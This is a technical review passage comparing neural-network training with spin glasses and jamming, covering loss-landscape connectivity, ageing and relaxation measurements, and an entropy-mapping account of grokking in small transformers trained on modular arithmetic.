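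These networks had one hidden layer and hence two layers of weights, so the proposed mapping turns them into the p = 2 model, the one without exponentially many valleys. Choromanska and colleagues also had to rescale the network losses with a fitted formula, because the losses did not change with size as spin-glass energies do. In both systems, the spread of final values narrowed as size increased.

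Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, tested the spin-glass theory more directly by simulating the p = 3 model. For each system size, they started 5,000 downhill searches at random points. With few spins, the searches stopped at widely scattered energies, but with many they stopped in a narrow band just above −1.633N, as the theory predicts. Sagun and colleagues call this level the floor.

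Sagun and colleagues then looked for a floor in the training loss of neural networks. They trained a "teacher" network on half of MNIST and used its output probabilities as the labels for the other half. A "student" network at least as large as the teacher could copy it exactly, so a perfect solution existed. None of the students reached a training loss of zero. The smallest stopped at 0.0183 and the larger ones at 0.0172, 0.0170 and 0.0168, which they took for a floor.

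Some or all of the apparent floor may have a simpler explanation. If the loss was ordinary cross-entropy, the average of −ln p weighted by the teacher's probabilities, its minimum is above zero whenever the teacher is unsure. For an image to which the teacher gives 90 per cent to one digit and 10 per cent to another, even a perfect copy of the teacher has a loss of 0.33.

On MNIST with its usual labels, full-batch gradient descent and SGD had almost the same training curve. If the landscape had many traps at high loss, SGD should have done better because of its noise. Sagun and colleagues suggested that spin glasses and neural networks may both be instances of a more general high-dimensional phenomenon, but did not claim that the two are equivalent.

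### Structured disorder

The couplings of a spin glass are random, fixed and independent of one another. A training set is also random and fixed, but its parts are related, which Mézard (2023) calls structured disorder in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but the digits occupy a curved region of only about 15 dimensions in the space of possible images. Researchers estimate this number from how quickly the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as the number of images P grows. In D dimensions the distance scales as P^(−1/D), so ten times as many images bring neighbours 14 per cent closer in 15 dimensions but only 0.3 per cent closer in 784. Natural data also contain long-range correlations and parts made of smaller parts.

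Mézard reports that training a neural network differs from searching for low-energy states in a spin glass. Plain SGD finds low-loss weights near its starting point, and such weights are not rare. The loss landscape is therefore less rough than the energy landscape of a spin glass.

Theorists can include some of this structure. In *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, Tsironis and Moustakas (2025) calculated the average number of critical points for a single neuron with correlated inputs. The result depends on the whole spectrum of the correlations. They find models taken directly from spin-glass theory unconvincing as stand-ins for modern networks, and note that the alternatives describe only a handful of neurons, a limit that also applies to their own calculation.

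Overparameterised networks can fit even random labels, so structure in the data cannot be the only reason training is easy. The number of weights must matter too.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

In the spherical p-spin model at low temperature, the likely arrangements lie in thin bands around a few of the deepest critical points. High barriers separate the bands, and Subag explains that their centres are nearly at right angles. Two neural networks trained from different random weights also reach different solutions, and a straight line between them usually passes through a region of high loss.

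A curved path between two trained networks can avoid the loss barrier on the straight line between them. Draxler and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, and Garipov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, independently found such paths, along which the loss stays about the same. Draxler and colleagues used a method that chemists developed to find the easiest route between two molecular arrangements. It places a chain of points between the endpoints and moves them toward lower loss, while simulated springs keep them from bunching together. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a proof by Nguyen (2019) that, for a class of overparameterised networks, the region below any given loss is a single connected piece.

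A network with two weights shows how perfect solutions can be connected by a curve of zero loss. Suppose the output is the product ab of the weights and the target is 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are perfect solutions. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the loss is 0.32, but it stays at zero along the curve ab = 1. In *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, E, Ma and colleagues (2020) mention the general result that, with m weights and n training examples, the perfect solutions form a surface of dimension m − n. Here m = 2 and n = 1, so the surface is a curve.

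The curve has two separate branches, however, because a and b can both be negative. To get from (2, 0.5) to (−2, −0.5) the network must pass through ab = 0, where the loss is 1. Adding a second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output is now ab + cd, and the following route keeps it equal to 1:

| Step | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise c | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
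| Transfer the work to the second unit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reverse a, which now has no effect | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Transfer the work back | −2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower c | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When a network has spare units, some can change while others maintain its performance. Adding units therefore lowers the barriers in its loss landscape, whereas adding spins to a spin glass raises them.

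These findings are strong evidence against a literal spin-glass picture of large networks, but training could still be slow. Gradient descent may not find a low-loss path even where one exists, and a level path has no slope to follow. Solutions that fit the training data perfectly can also be connected without being equally good, and E and colleagues note that some generalise very poorly.

Some networks also have real barriers. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the barrier between two competing states of a small deep network. The states differ in the rank of the weights, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the weights carry. Along the lowest route out of the metastable state, the loss rises by only about 0.003. Measured escape times imply a far higher effective barrier, so training evidently does not follow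 that route.

### Jammed and loose networks

Another comparison from physics puts the number of weights at the centre. Particles that repel only on contact can move freely in a large box. As the density increases, there comes a point, the jamming transition, where they no longer fit without overlapping, and the packing becomes a disordered solid. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared this with fitting a training set:

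| Particles | Network |
| --- | --- |
| Positions | Weights |
| An overlapping pair | A training example the network has not fitted |
| Energy of the overlaps | Loss |
| Density | Training examples per weight |
| Loose particles, zero energy | Enough weights, zero loss |
| Jammed particles, positive energy | Too few weights, training stuck at a positive loss |

The match is closest for the quadratic hinge loss. If y is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and f is the network's output, each example has an overlap Δ = 1 − yf. Its loss is ½Δ² when Δ is positive and zero otherwise. Two overlapping spheres have the same energy, with Δ as the depth of the overlap.

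Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, explain why a large network should not get stuck. Let N be the number of weights, P the number of examples and N_Δ the number of examples not yet fitted. The Hessian of the loss has two parts. One is never negative, but it resists motion in at most N_Δ directions, one for each unfitted example. The other comes from the curvature of the network's output, and it points downwards in some fraction C₀ of the N directions. A minimum with positive loss needs enough unfitted examples to block all those downward directions:

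P ≥ N_Δ ≥ C₀N

With more than P/C₀ weights, no poor minimum can trap the network. For smooth tanh units, Spigler and colleagues measured C₀ at about 0.43, so the limit is roughly 2.3 weights per example. For ReLUs, C₀ is one half, but kinks in the loss surface stabilise up to a quarter of the directions, which raises the limit to four weights per example.

The argument is not a full proof, because it relies on measured values of C₀ and assumes that the output stays sensitive to nearly all the weights. Bad starting weights or a very narrow layer can violate this assumption, and then even a network with many weights can get stuck.

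To locate the transition, Spigler and colleagues shrank a large network for each P until training no longer reached zero loss. They did this for random points with random labels and for MNIST digits sorted into odd and even. In both cases the number of unfitted examples per weight jumped from zero to a finite value. The structure of the data shifted the transition considerably. Depth hardly affected it, whereas in the spin-glass mapping depth sets p, which determines the whole landscape.

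Networks jam more like ellipses than like spheres. Jammed spheres have as many contacts as degrees of freedom, but jammed ellipses and networks have fewer, which leaves many flat directions even at the transition. Geiger and colleagues found that the overlaps Δ follow power laws near the transition. In packings of particles, such laws accompany avalanches, in which a small change rearranges many contacts at once, and a landscape of valleys within valleys. Geiger and colleagues infer that networks near the transition may learn in similar bursts.

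The transition also affects generalisation. As the number of weights grows, the test error falls, rises to a sharp peak at the transition, and then falls slowly. Stopping training early removes the peak. *Perspective* (2020) combines jamming in one phase diagram with the distinction between "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move, and training that changes what the units respond to.

The number of constraints also determines whether gradient noise fades, as it does in loose networks, or persists, as it does in jammed ones. The same is true of Sadrtdinov and colleagues' circles on a sphere.

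### Which landscapes are rugged

A network's loss landscape is most glass-like when the network has barely enough weights, or too few, to satisfy its constraints. Training very small networks can also end at widely different losses, and restricting weights to two values can leave solutions isolated from one another, even in a single neuron. Wide networks with freely adjustable weights and sensible starting values mostly have a broad, connected region of low loss.

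The grokking experiments appear to belong with the wide networks. The best evidence is that the network in the division experiment fitted its training examples quickly, so whatever then delayed generalisation, the network was not stuck in a valley where it answered those examples badly. The limit of four weights per example cannot settle the question, because it applies to two-way classification. The division network chose among 97 answers and had to rank the correct one above 96 others, so its 4,656 training equations imposed about 447,000 constraints on some 400,000 weights.

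A network can also keep moving slowly after that point even if the landscape has no valleys. Spigler and colleagues note that under the cross-entropy loss an overparameterised network never comes to rest, because the loss reaches zero only if the weights grow without limit. Distinguishing this drift from the slowing of a glass requires measurements at different times during training, because the shape of the landscape alone does not determine how fast a network moves across it.

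## Does ordinary training slow down and age as a glass does?

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested several image classifiers and a quenched spin glass for ageing. They found ageing in every network, although in large networks it stopped once the loss was close to zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen later ran the test on networks in a proper heat bath and found ageing only in those with too few weights or a weight penalty.

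### Measuring how far the weights move

Baity-Jesi and colleagues used the two-time mean-square displacement:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

M is the number of weights, t_w is the number of training steps before the measurement starts, and t is the number of steps after that. If the weights wander at random under steady noise, Δ is proportional to t, whatever the value of t_w. In an ageing system, the same displacement takes longer when t_w is larger.

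Their glass was the spherical p-spin model with p = 3, after the quench described earlier. Its energy falls as a power of time. The displacement Δ first rises to a plateau in the same way for every waiting time, and the plateau's height measures how far the spins move while the system stays near one arrangement. The system leaves the plateau later when the waiting time is longer. After a very long time Δ approaches 2, its value for two unrelated points on the sphere.

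The four networks were a "toy" network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 20 million. The data were MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Baity-Jesi and colleagues used plain SGD with a fixed learning rate, and usually kept training long after the network had fitted every example.

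### Three stages of training

| Stage | Training loss | Displacement curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | Roughly constant | The same for all waiting times |
| Descent | Falls by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in time | Slower for longer waiting times |
| Diffusion | Close to zero, falling very slowly | The same for all waiting times, after a correction for noise |

Ageing therefore occurs during the descent and stops once the loss is near zero. The slope is then almost flat, and only the noise from the random batches still moves the weights. Their motion depends on the strength of that noise and no longer on how long training has lasted. Baity-Jesi and colleagues call this interrupted ageing. By contrast, the 3-spin model continues to age even when its energy is close to its final value.

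The correction for noise matters because gradient noise fades as the loss falls, and fading noise can look like ageing. Suppose a weight moves only by random kicks, and the kick at step s has variance c/s. Its average squared displacement t steps after a wait of t_w steps is then c ln(1 + t/t_w). This reaches c after about 1,700 steps if the wait was 1,000 steps, and after about 17,000 if the wait was 10,000. The weight appears to age even though no loss landscape affects its motion.

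Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore divided each curve by the variance of the single-example gradients at the start of the measurement. In the example, this means dividing by c/t_w, which leaves approximately t when t is much shorter than t_w, so the curves coincide. In the real networks, the curves from the diffusion stage also coincided, but those from the descent still depended on the waiting time. So fading noise does not seem to explain the ageing during the descent.

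The correction is approximate because the noise keeps changing during the measurement. The corrected curves coincided less well in deeper versions of ResNet, and the ResNet-18 run was too short to fully enter the diffusion stage. The evidence for interrupted ageing is strongest in the smaller networks.

### Flat directions instead of barriers

Baity-Jesi and colleagues had two reasons for thinking that barriers do not cause the slowdown. First, the loss got close to zero. In a landscape like that of the 3-spin model, a system with as many degrees of freedom as these networks would need an exponentially long time to cross the barriers on the way to the bottom. Second, the toy network also aged, even though it resembles a network that Freeman and Bruna had proved has no bad local minima if the hidden layer is large enough.

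Their alternative explanation is that more and more directions become almost flat as the loss falls, so the slope driving the weights shrinks. The 3-spin model slows down after a quench for much the same reason. As its energy falls, fewer directions lead downhill, and it ends up drifting along the edges of valleys. The main difference is that the 3-spin model stalls near its highest valleys, while the networks reach the bottom.

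A single weight can age even without noise, disorder or barriers. Suppose its loss is e^(−w), which resembles the cross-entropy loss of an example that the network already answers correctly. If w moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, it eventually grows as ln t, so after a time t_w it needs about 1.7 t_w more to increase by 1.

*High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) solves a case with many directions, the p = 2 spin model. The model has only two minima, both global, yet for a very large system the energy per spin at time t is still 3/(8t) above its lowest value. The system's component along each eigenvector of the model's random matrix decays at a rate set by the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the largest one. In a large matrix some gaps are arbitrarily small. At time t, the directions with gaps of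 about 1/t are still relaxing, so the next comparable change takes roughly as long as the system has already been relaxing.

Ageing is therefore poor evidence of a rugged landscape. But the evidence for flat directions in real networks is also indirect. Baity-Jesi and colleagues inferred them from how the weights moved and from other researchers' measurements of the curvature.

### The network with ten hidden units

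To test whether the large number of weights explained why the toy network behaved differently from a glass, Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut its hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10. The network then had about 31,000 weights, fewer than the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The loss no longer approached zero and seemed to settle at a higher value. The displacement curves now coincided at short times and later separated according to the waiting time, as in the 3-spin model. They took this as a possible sign that the network was trapped in a bad local minimum.

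They conjectured that a phase transition separates an easy phase, in which large networks descend to the bottom of the loss landscape along flat directions, from a hard phase, in which small networks move through a rough landscape as a glass does. This fits the comparison with jamming, but reducing the number of units changed the noise as well as the landscape. A network that cannot fit its examples keeps its gradient noise, so the small network was also more like a glass held at a fixed temperature. Training both networks with the same constant noise would separate the two effects.

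### Two transitions in a heat bath

Kerr Winter and Janssen used such noise and trained about ten thousand networks, many for more than a hundred hours of processor time. The networks had six hidden layers of equal width and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The main task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, with each of the 60,000 images reduced to ten numbers. They repeated much of the analysis on CIFAR-10.

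They first mapped where training ends up for different numbers of weights and different values of λ, the strength of the L2 penalty (λ/2)|W|² added to the quadratic hinge loss. They trained with SGD followed by a short period of full-batch gradient descent.

Without a penalty, the final loss fell from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ as the network grew past 0.18 weights per example, or roughly 10,800 weights. This is the jamming transition from the previous section. It lies far below the limit of four weights per example that Spigler and colleagues derived, because that limit guarantees an escape from poor minima, and a given dataset can need fewer weights. Even above 0.18, networks trained from some starting weights did not fit all their examples.

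The other transition depends on λ. Physicists call it the topology trivialisation transition, and it occurs when a smooth force competes with a random landscape. The landscape has many minima unless the smooth force is strong enough to leave only one. Bonnaire and colleagues give the example of a spin glass in an external field. Its minima occupy a band on the sphere, which shrinks as the field grows until only one minimum is left.

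In the networks, the smooth force is the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. When λ is large, every weight goes to zero, the output is zero, and the hinge loss is ½ for every example. Kerr Winter and Janssen found that the loss dropped below ½ at a λ of about 0.03, though the exact point varied with the starting weights. At λ = 0.04, ten networks with different starting weights all ended at zero. At λ = 0.01, they ended at different distances from one another and with different losses. Distance alone would not prove that the minima were different, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing what the network computes or its loss.

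Any positive λ removes the jamming transition, since the penalty tilts the flat regions of zero loss. This leaves three kinds of network in which slow motion is possible:

| Kind | λ | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regularised | 0.01 | 4,830 |
| Underparameterised | 0 | 4,830 |
| Overparameterised | 0 | about 26,700 |

In the relaxation measurements, only small networks had a weight penalty, and these could not have fitted all the digits even without it. Many grokking experiments use a large network with a weight penalty, which the measurements do not cover. Chan and colleagues have since reported ageing in a network that groks.

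### Relaxation time and temperature

To measure relaxation, Kerr Winter and Janssen first moved each network into a low region with SGD. They then switched to Langevin dynamics at a temperature T and waited, usually for 20,000 steps. Their measure is the overlap function:

Q(t, t_w) = the average fraction of weights that differ by less than ε between t_w and t_w + t

Q, the fraction of weights that have moved by no more than ε, starts at 1 and falls as the weights move. The relaxation time, τ₉₀, is the time at which Q reaches 0.9. Relaxation times for different kinds of network are not comparable because ε ranged from 1/300 of the spread of the weights in the regularised networks to 1/6000 in the overparameterised ones.

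At high temperature, τ₉₀ was proportional to 1/T in all three kinds. Weights that wander independently would do the same. Their diffusion constant is D = μT/P, where μ is the learning rate and P the number of training examples. P appears because the loss is an average over the examples, whereas the energy of a physical system is a sum over its parts. The fraction of weights still within ε is

Q = erf(ε/√(4Dt))

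where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. Q equals 0.9 when ε/√(4Dt) is about 1.16, which gives

τ₉₀ ≈ ε²P/(5.4 μT)

Halving the temperature therefore doubles the relaxation time. For the Arrhenius liquid in the earlier example, the same halving multiplied it by about 22,000.

At low temperature, the relaxation time of the regularised and underparameterised networks stopped following the 1/T law and levelled off at its T = 0 value, because the weights were still moving down the loss gradient. Kerr Winter and Janssen suspect that these networks were trapped in basins of the loss landscape. In overparameterised networks, the 1/T law held at every temperature they tried, and the relaxation time grew without limit only as T approached zero, because only noise can move the weights on a flat region of zero loss.

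Kerr Winter and Janssen conclude that the networks lack the defining property of a glass, a relaxation time that diverges at a temperature above zero. The evidence is good for overparameterised networks. It is weaker for the other two kinds, because they are out of equilibrium below the temperature where their behaviour changes, and a relaxation time measured there depends on the waiting time. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show how long they would take to relax in equilibrium. However, their relaxation time did not rise steeply as they were cooled towards that temperature, as a liquid's would.

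The small threshold ε is a further limitation. In a liquid, the threshold is normally larger than the distance a caged particle rattles, so that only escapes count. Here a weight counts as having moved once it shifts by a fraction of a per cent of the spread, which it might do without leaving its basin. Kerr Winter and Janssen varied the threshold fiftyfold and got curves of the same shape, but testing much larger thresholds would have required longer runs than any they did.

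### Two apparent matches with theory

One version of mode-coupling theory, a simplified theory of how structural glasses slow down, predicts that a correlation decays as t^(−0.5). When Kerr Winter and Janssen divided time by τ₉₀, their curves for different temperatures fell onto one curve at short and intermediate times, and this curve decayed as t^(−0.48). They count the exponent as a point of agreement.

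But the error-function formula gives the same exponent. When t is large, erf(ε/√(4Dt)) is close to ε/√(πDt), which decays as t^(−0.5). The formula also depends only on Dt/ε², so its curves must coincide when time is divided by τ₉₀. Weights that diffuse freely would therefore produce both results without any glassy behaviour. This makes the exponent weak evidence for the theory, although free diffusion does not explain the low-temperature curves, where the weights are not free.

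Kerr Winter and Janssen themselves reject a second match. In the regularised networks, the final value of Q varied with temperature as T^(−0.48), and another version of the theory predicts an exponent of −0.5 for the corresponding quantity. They then calculated the effect of the penalty (λ/2)|W|² alone, with no data. Under this penalty, a weight has variance T/(λP), so its typical distance from the centre grows as √T, and the chance of finding it within a fixed small window falls as 1/√T. The calculated values were also similar to the measured ones. They conclude that the power law comes from the regularisation and is "not a signature of glassy behaviour".

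The same bowl explains why the weights of regularised networks stop spreading after a long time. With T = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and P = 60,000 examples, T/(λP) is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, close to the level at which the squared displacement flattened in runs with SGD. This calculation is worth doing before attributing a plateau in a network trained with weight decay to caging.

### Caging, and weights that hardly move

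Caging would appear as a plateau in the displacement, between the fast and slow parts of the motion. Kerr Winter and Janssen found no plateau that they could attribute to caging. The regularised and underparameterised networks had a small plateau at short times and low temperatures, but it also appeared at T = 0, so thermal noise slowly driving the network over a barrier could not have caused it.

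They suggest that the shape of the basins is responsible. In a liquid, neighbouring particles form cages of a typical size, which take a typical time to escape. The basins of a loss landscape may be far wider in some directions than in others and have no typical size. Motion in different directions would then leave its plateau at different times, blurring the plateaus together. The ten-unit network of Baity-Jesi and colleagues did show something like the start of a plateau, but it was trained with SGD, on full photographs and with a different loss, and neither study isolates which of these differences matters.

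The networks shared one feature with glasses that is harder to dismiss. As a liquid approaches the glass transition, its particles split into mobile and immobile groups, a pattern called dynamic heterogeneity. The weights of the MNIST networks also split into two groups at low temperature, one moving much further than the other. On CIFAR-10, the regularised and underparameterised networks had the same split, but the overparameterised ones did not.

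In a liquid, the mobile particles cluster because a particle can move only if its neighbours make room. Weights have no such neighbours, but Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the mobile weights may be organised in some other way, which might help with pruning, the removal of unneeded weights. Some weights may also be immobile for a simpler reason. If a ReLU unit is off for every training example, the loss gives no gradient to the weights leading into it, so they would barely move at low temperature. Checking whether the immobile weights belong to such units would show whether this is the cause.

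### Ageing in the heat bath

The regularised and underparameterised networks aged only at low temperatures, where the landscape controls the motion. The longer the wait, the longer they took to relax, and this effect was stronger in the regularised networks. Waiting times ranged from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, too narrow a range to estimate an exponent.

Overparameterised networks did not age at any temperature. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw large networks age during the descent, but Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring later, after SGD had brought the loss close to zero. Their overparameterised networks were then in what Baity-Jesi and colleagues would call the diffusion stage. In both studies, large networks without a weight penalty did not age after they had fitted their examples.

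| Signature of a glass | In networks | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow fall in energy | Present | Large networks still reach a loss near zero |
| Stalling at high energy | Conditional | Needs too few weights or a weight penalty |
| Ageing | Conditional | Occurs during the descent; later only with too few weights or a weight penalty |
| Relaxation time that diverges above zero temperature | Absent | Grows as 1/T, then levels off or keeps growing as 1/T |
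| Caging | Absent | The ten-unit network gives a hint of it |
| Change from one minimum to many | Present | Occurs at a λ of about 0.03 |
| Mobile and immobile groups | Conditional | Missing in overparameterised networks on CIFAR-10 |
| Curves that coincide after rescaling time | Present | Holds at short and intermediate times; in glasses it holds at long times |
| Power-law decay near −0.5 | Present | Free wandering gives the same exponent |

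### Later measurements

Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, followed up the result for small networks. They trained networks of about 70 weights on 1,000 examples from a problem about the stable arrangements of three atoms. Other researchers had already found about 10 minima in these networks' loss landscapes with one hidden layer, 1,000 with two and 10,000 with three. All three networks aged in much the same way.

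They measured the time t* that the weights need to reach a fixed displacement after a waiting time t_w, and found that t* grows as t_w^μ. On MNIST, μ was 0.709 ± 0.017 for networks of several widths, so waiting ten times longer makes the network about five times slower. They call this subageing, since simple ageing means μ = 1. They then tried a chain of three hidden units, one per layer, with 15 weights. It also slowed down with age, although a day of searching found only a single pair of minima.

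Herrera Segura and colleagues describe the dynamics of all these networks as glassy. The comparison is less convincing for the chain, because a glass has an enormous number of arrangements and the chain seems to have almost none. The group also reports that the curves for different waiting times converge at long times, which has no counterpart in standard glass models.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues found that displacement at the bottom of the landscape looked like ordinary diffusion, but other measurements differ. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, found that under SGD the squared displacement grows faster than t early in training and more slowly than t later, and that this is not unique to deep networks. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, also found a power law with an unusual exponent,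 in a ResNet-18 whose weights kept moving long after its performance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had levelled off. They explain it by the optimiser's settings, the structure of the gradient noise and the curvature at the end of training, without invoking glassy behaviour.

Ageing can also differ between parts of one network. In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a ten-layer network on 2,000 MNIST digits. The weights and the signals inside the network both move like particles at a very low temperature, while the training images and labels stay fixed at the two ends. For a while the energy fell and the test accuracy rose with the logarithm of time, and the network aged. Then the network as a whole seemed to settle.

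Only the central layers had settled. They relaxed quickly, like a liquid, and their relaxation time stopped growing with age. The layers near the input and output were still out of equilibrium and behaved like a solid. An average over all the weights, such as Δ or Q, could miss this kind of ageing. Huang and colleagues did not train their network in the ordinary way, so the layered pattern may not carry over to SGD, but the same layer-by-layer measurement would be easy to make in an ordinary network.

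## Is memorisation a glassy state and grokking its slow relaxation?

Kerr Winter and Janssen measured how the weights move in networks that were not grokking. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the glass account of grokking, instead began by estimating how much of weight space memorising networks and generalising networks each occupy at the same training loss. They then compared these amounts with the path that training takes.

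### Measuring a region of weight space

The measured quantity is the Boltzmann entropy S(L, A), the logarithm of the volume of weight space where the training loss is close to L and the test accuracy is close to A. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had already mapped it for a small network that classifies points in a spiral pattern. At very low training loss, the states with the highest entropy also had very high test accuracy.

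Drawing weights at random cannot produce such a map, because networks with a low loss are too rare. The grokking tasks below have 2,244 training equations with 67 possible answers each, so independent random guesses would all be right with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁰⁹⁸.

Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states*, found a way around this problem for systems of spins. Their method is easiest to follow with the box of 100 coins from the first section. The aim is to estimate g(n), the number of arrangements with n heads:

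1. Set g(n) to 1 for every n.
2. Pick a coin at random and consider flipping it. Accept the flip with probability g(old n)/g(new n), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply g at the current n by a factor f, for example 2.7.
4. Once the walk has visited every n about equally often, replace f by √f, clear the visit counts and carry on. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Step 3 makes the walk less likely to move to an n it has visited often, which pushes it towards rare arrangements. Shaking the box would produce 100 heads about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but this walk soon spends as much time there as at 50 heads. In the final estimate, g(50) should be about 10²⁹ times g(100), an entropy difference of about 67. According to *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, a longer description of the method, the error of the estimate shrinks with ln f. In *Fast Algorithm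 to Calculate Density of States*, Belardinelli and Pereyra made the correction shrink as 1/t at late times t instead of in steps. Zhang and colleagues used a similar schedule.

Weights vary continuously, so Zhang and colleagues used a version of the method based on molecular dynamics, which gives each weight a velocity as well as a position. Junghans, Perez and Vogel (2014), in *Molecular Dynamics in the Multicanonical Ensemble*, showed that this family of methods is closely related to metadynamics, a technique that drives a simulated molecule out of the states it has already visited. Each step for a network works as follows:

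1. Compute the training loss L and the test accuracy A, which locate the network on the map.
2. Read the slopes of the current entropy estimate at that location, and give each weight c the acceleration

   −(∂S/∂ln L)(∂ln L/∂c) − (∂S/∂A)(∂A/∂c)

3. Apply friction and random kicks, which hold the temperature at 1.
4. Move the weights, and add a small bump to the entropy estimate at the network's location.

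The second factor in each product is an ordinary gradient, so a step takes about as much computation as a training step. The first term pushes the network towards lower loss, as training would, if the estimated entropy rises with the loss, and towards higher loss if the entropy falls as the loss rises.

At a temperature of 1, the network spends time in each cell of the map in proportion to exp(S_true − S_estimate). If the estimate is 5 too low in one cell, the network visits that cell about 150 times as often as a correctly estimated one. The extra visits add bumps there until the error disappears. When the estimate is right everywhere, the network visits all cells equally often. The method leaves the zero point of the entropy undetermined, so only differences in entropy are meaningful.

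Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues used a smooth approximation. They took the network's score for the correct answer, subtracted its best score for a wrong answer, multiplied the difference by 7 and passed it through a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A lead of 0.5 counts as 0.97 of a correct answer, and a deficit of 0.5 as 0.03. Random networks with a high loss vastly outnumber the rest, so the researchers also added an artificial entropy at high loss to keep the walk in the region of interest, and subtracted it at the end.

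Unlike training, the walk uses the answers to the test examples, so it can steer towards networks that generalise or towards networks that fit the training set but fail on everything else.

### Three rules modulo 67

The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and about 215,000 weights. The training set was a random half of the 4,489 entries in a table modulo 67, which gives about 96 weights per training equation. For the ordinary training runs, Zhang and colleagues used full-batch AdamW for 10,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.

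| Rule modulo 67 | Answer for x = 40, y = 50 | Learning rate | Sampling steps | Result of training | Highest-entropy states at low loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 23 | 0.003 | 60 million | Generalises after a delay | Generalise |
| x² + y | 42 | 0.005 | 80 million | Generalises after a longer delay | Generalise |
| x³ + xy² + y | 34 | 0.01 | 20 million | Never generalises | Do not generalise |

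Eight walks ran in parallel and shared their estimates every 100,000 steps. A million steps took about 100 GPU-hours, so the addition map took about 6,000 GPU-hours. The network itself learns addition in a few thousand training steps.

The reflecting walls that keep the volume finite differ from layer to layer and are wide enough to cover the values that weights usually reach in training. Their position affects the entropy because a weight that does nothing can take any value between them. Doubling the distance between the walls adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the entropy for every such idle weight, and much less for a weight that the task tightly constrains. If generalising networks had 10,000 more idle weights than memorising ones, the doubling would widen the entropy gap by about 6,900. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high entropy of generalising networks to idle weights, citing evidence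 that such networks use only a small part of their units. The sign of the gap may well stay the same if the walls move, but its size is meaningful only for a given choice of walls.

### The L-shaped path

For the two rules that grok, the plot of test accuracy against the logarithm of training loss is L-shaped. Training loss first falls while test accuracy stays near the chance level of 1.5 per cent. Test accuracy then rises at very low training loss.

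Zhang and colleagues also traced the equilibrium curve, which gives the accuracy with the highest entropy at each loss. At low loss, accuracy on this curve is far higher than the accuracy reached in training. They call the gap the high-entropy advantage, and report that it is much larger here than in the networks without grokking that members of the group had studied before. The next section discusses whether generalising solutions have this advantage in general.

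A barrier would appear as a dip in entropy along the climb from memorising to generalising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some low loss the entropy were 1,000 for memorising networks, 980 at 50 per cent accuracy and 1,050 for generalising networks. States at 50 per cent would then be about 500 million times rarer than memorising ones, and a wandering network would take a very long time to find them. The maps showed no such dip. Zhang and colleagues also saw no barrier in the loss, and the equilibrium curve looked continuous at low loss, whereas a first-order transition should make it jump.

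They concluded that grokking is not a first-order transition, contrary to an earlier proposal by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, and that memorisation is not even a metastable state. They suggest that Rubin's group reached a different result because it used a different architecture and data. If nothing blocks the way to a larger region, the long delay needs another explanation. One could be that the network behaves like a glass, which is also far from equilibrium and approaches it slowly.

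The third rule, x³ + xy² + y, gives the account some independent support. On this view, waiting helps only if the equilibrium state generalises, and for this rule it does not. Some states on the map reached about 20 per cent accuracy, well above chance, but the highest-entropy ones failed the test, as the trained network did. This map also had the shortest sampling. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run when the map no longer changed much, but a map also stops changing if the walk has not yet found a small region.

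### Holding the weight norm at 30

According to the glass account, a liquid that cools slowly enough stays in equilibrium, so a network that does not grok should follow the equilibrium curve. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing grokking with a method from *Omnigrok*, rescaling all the weights after every step to keep their norm at 30. They mapped networks of three widths on addition, and each map took nearly 4,000 GPU-hours.

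All three networks generalised without a delay, after almost the same number of steps. Their training paths ran just below the equilibrium curve. The region of severe memorisation disappeared from the map, because the walk no longer found networks with very low loss and very poor test accuracy at this norm.

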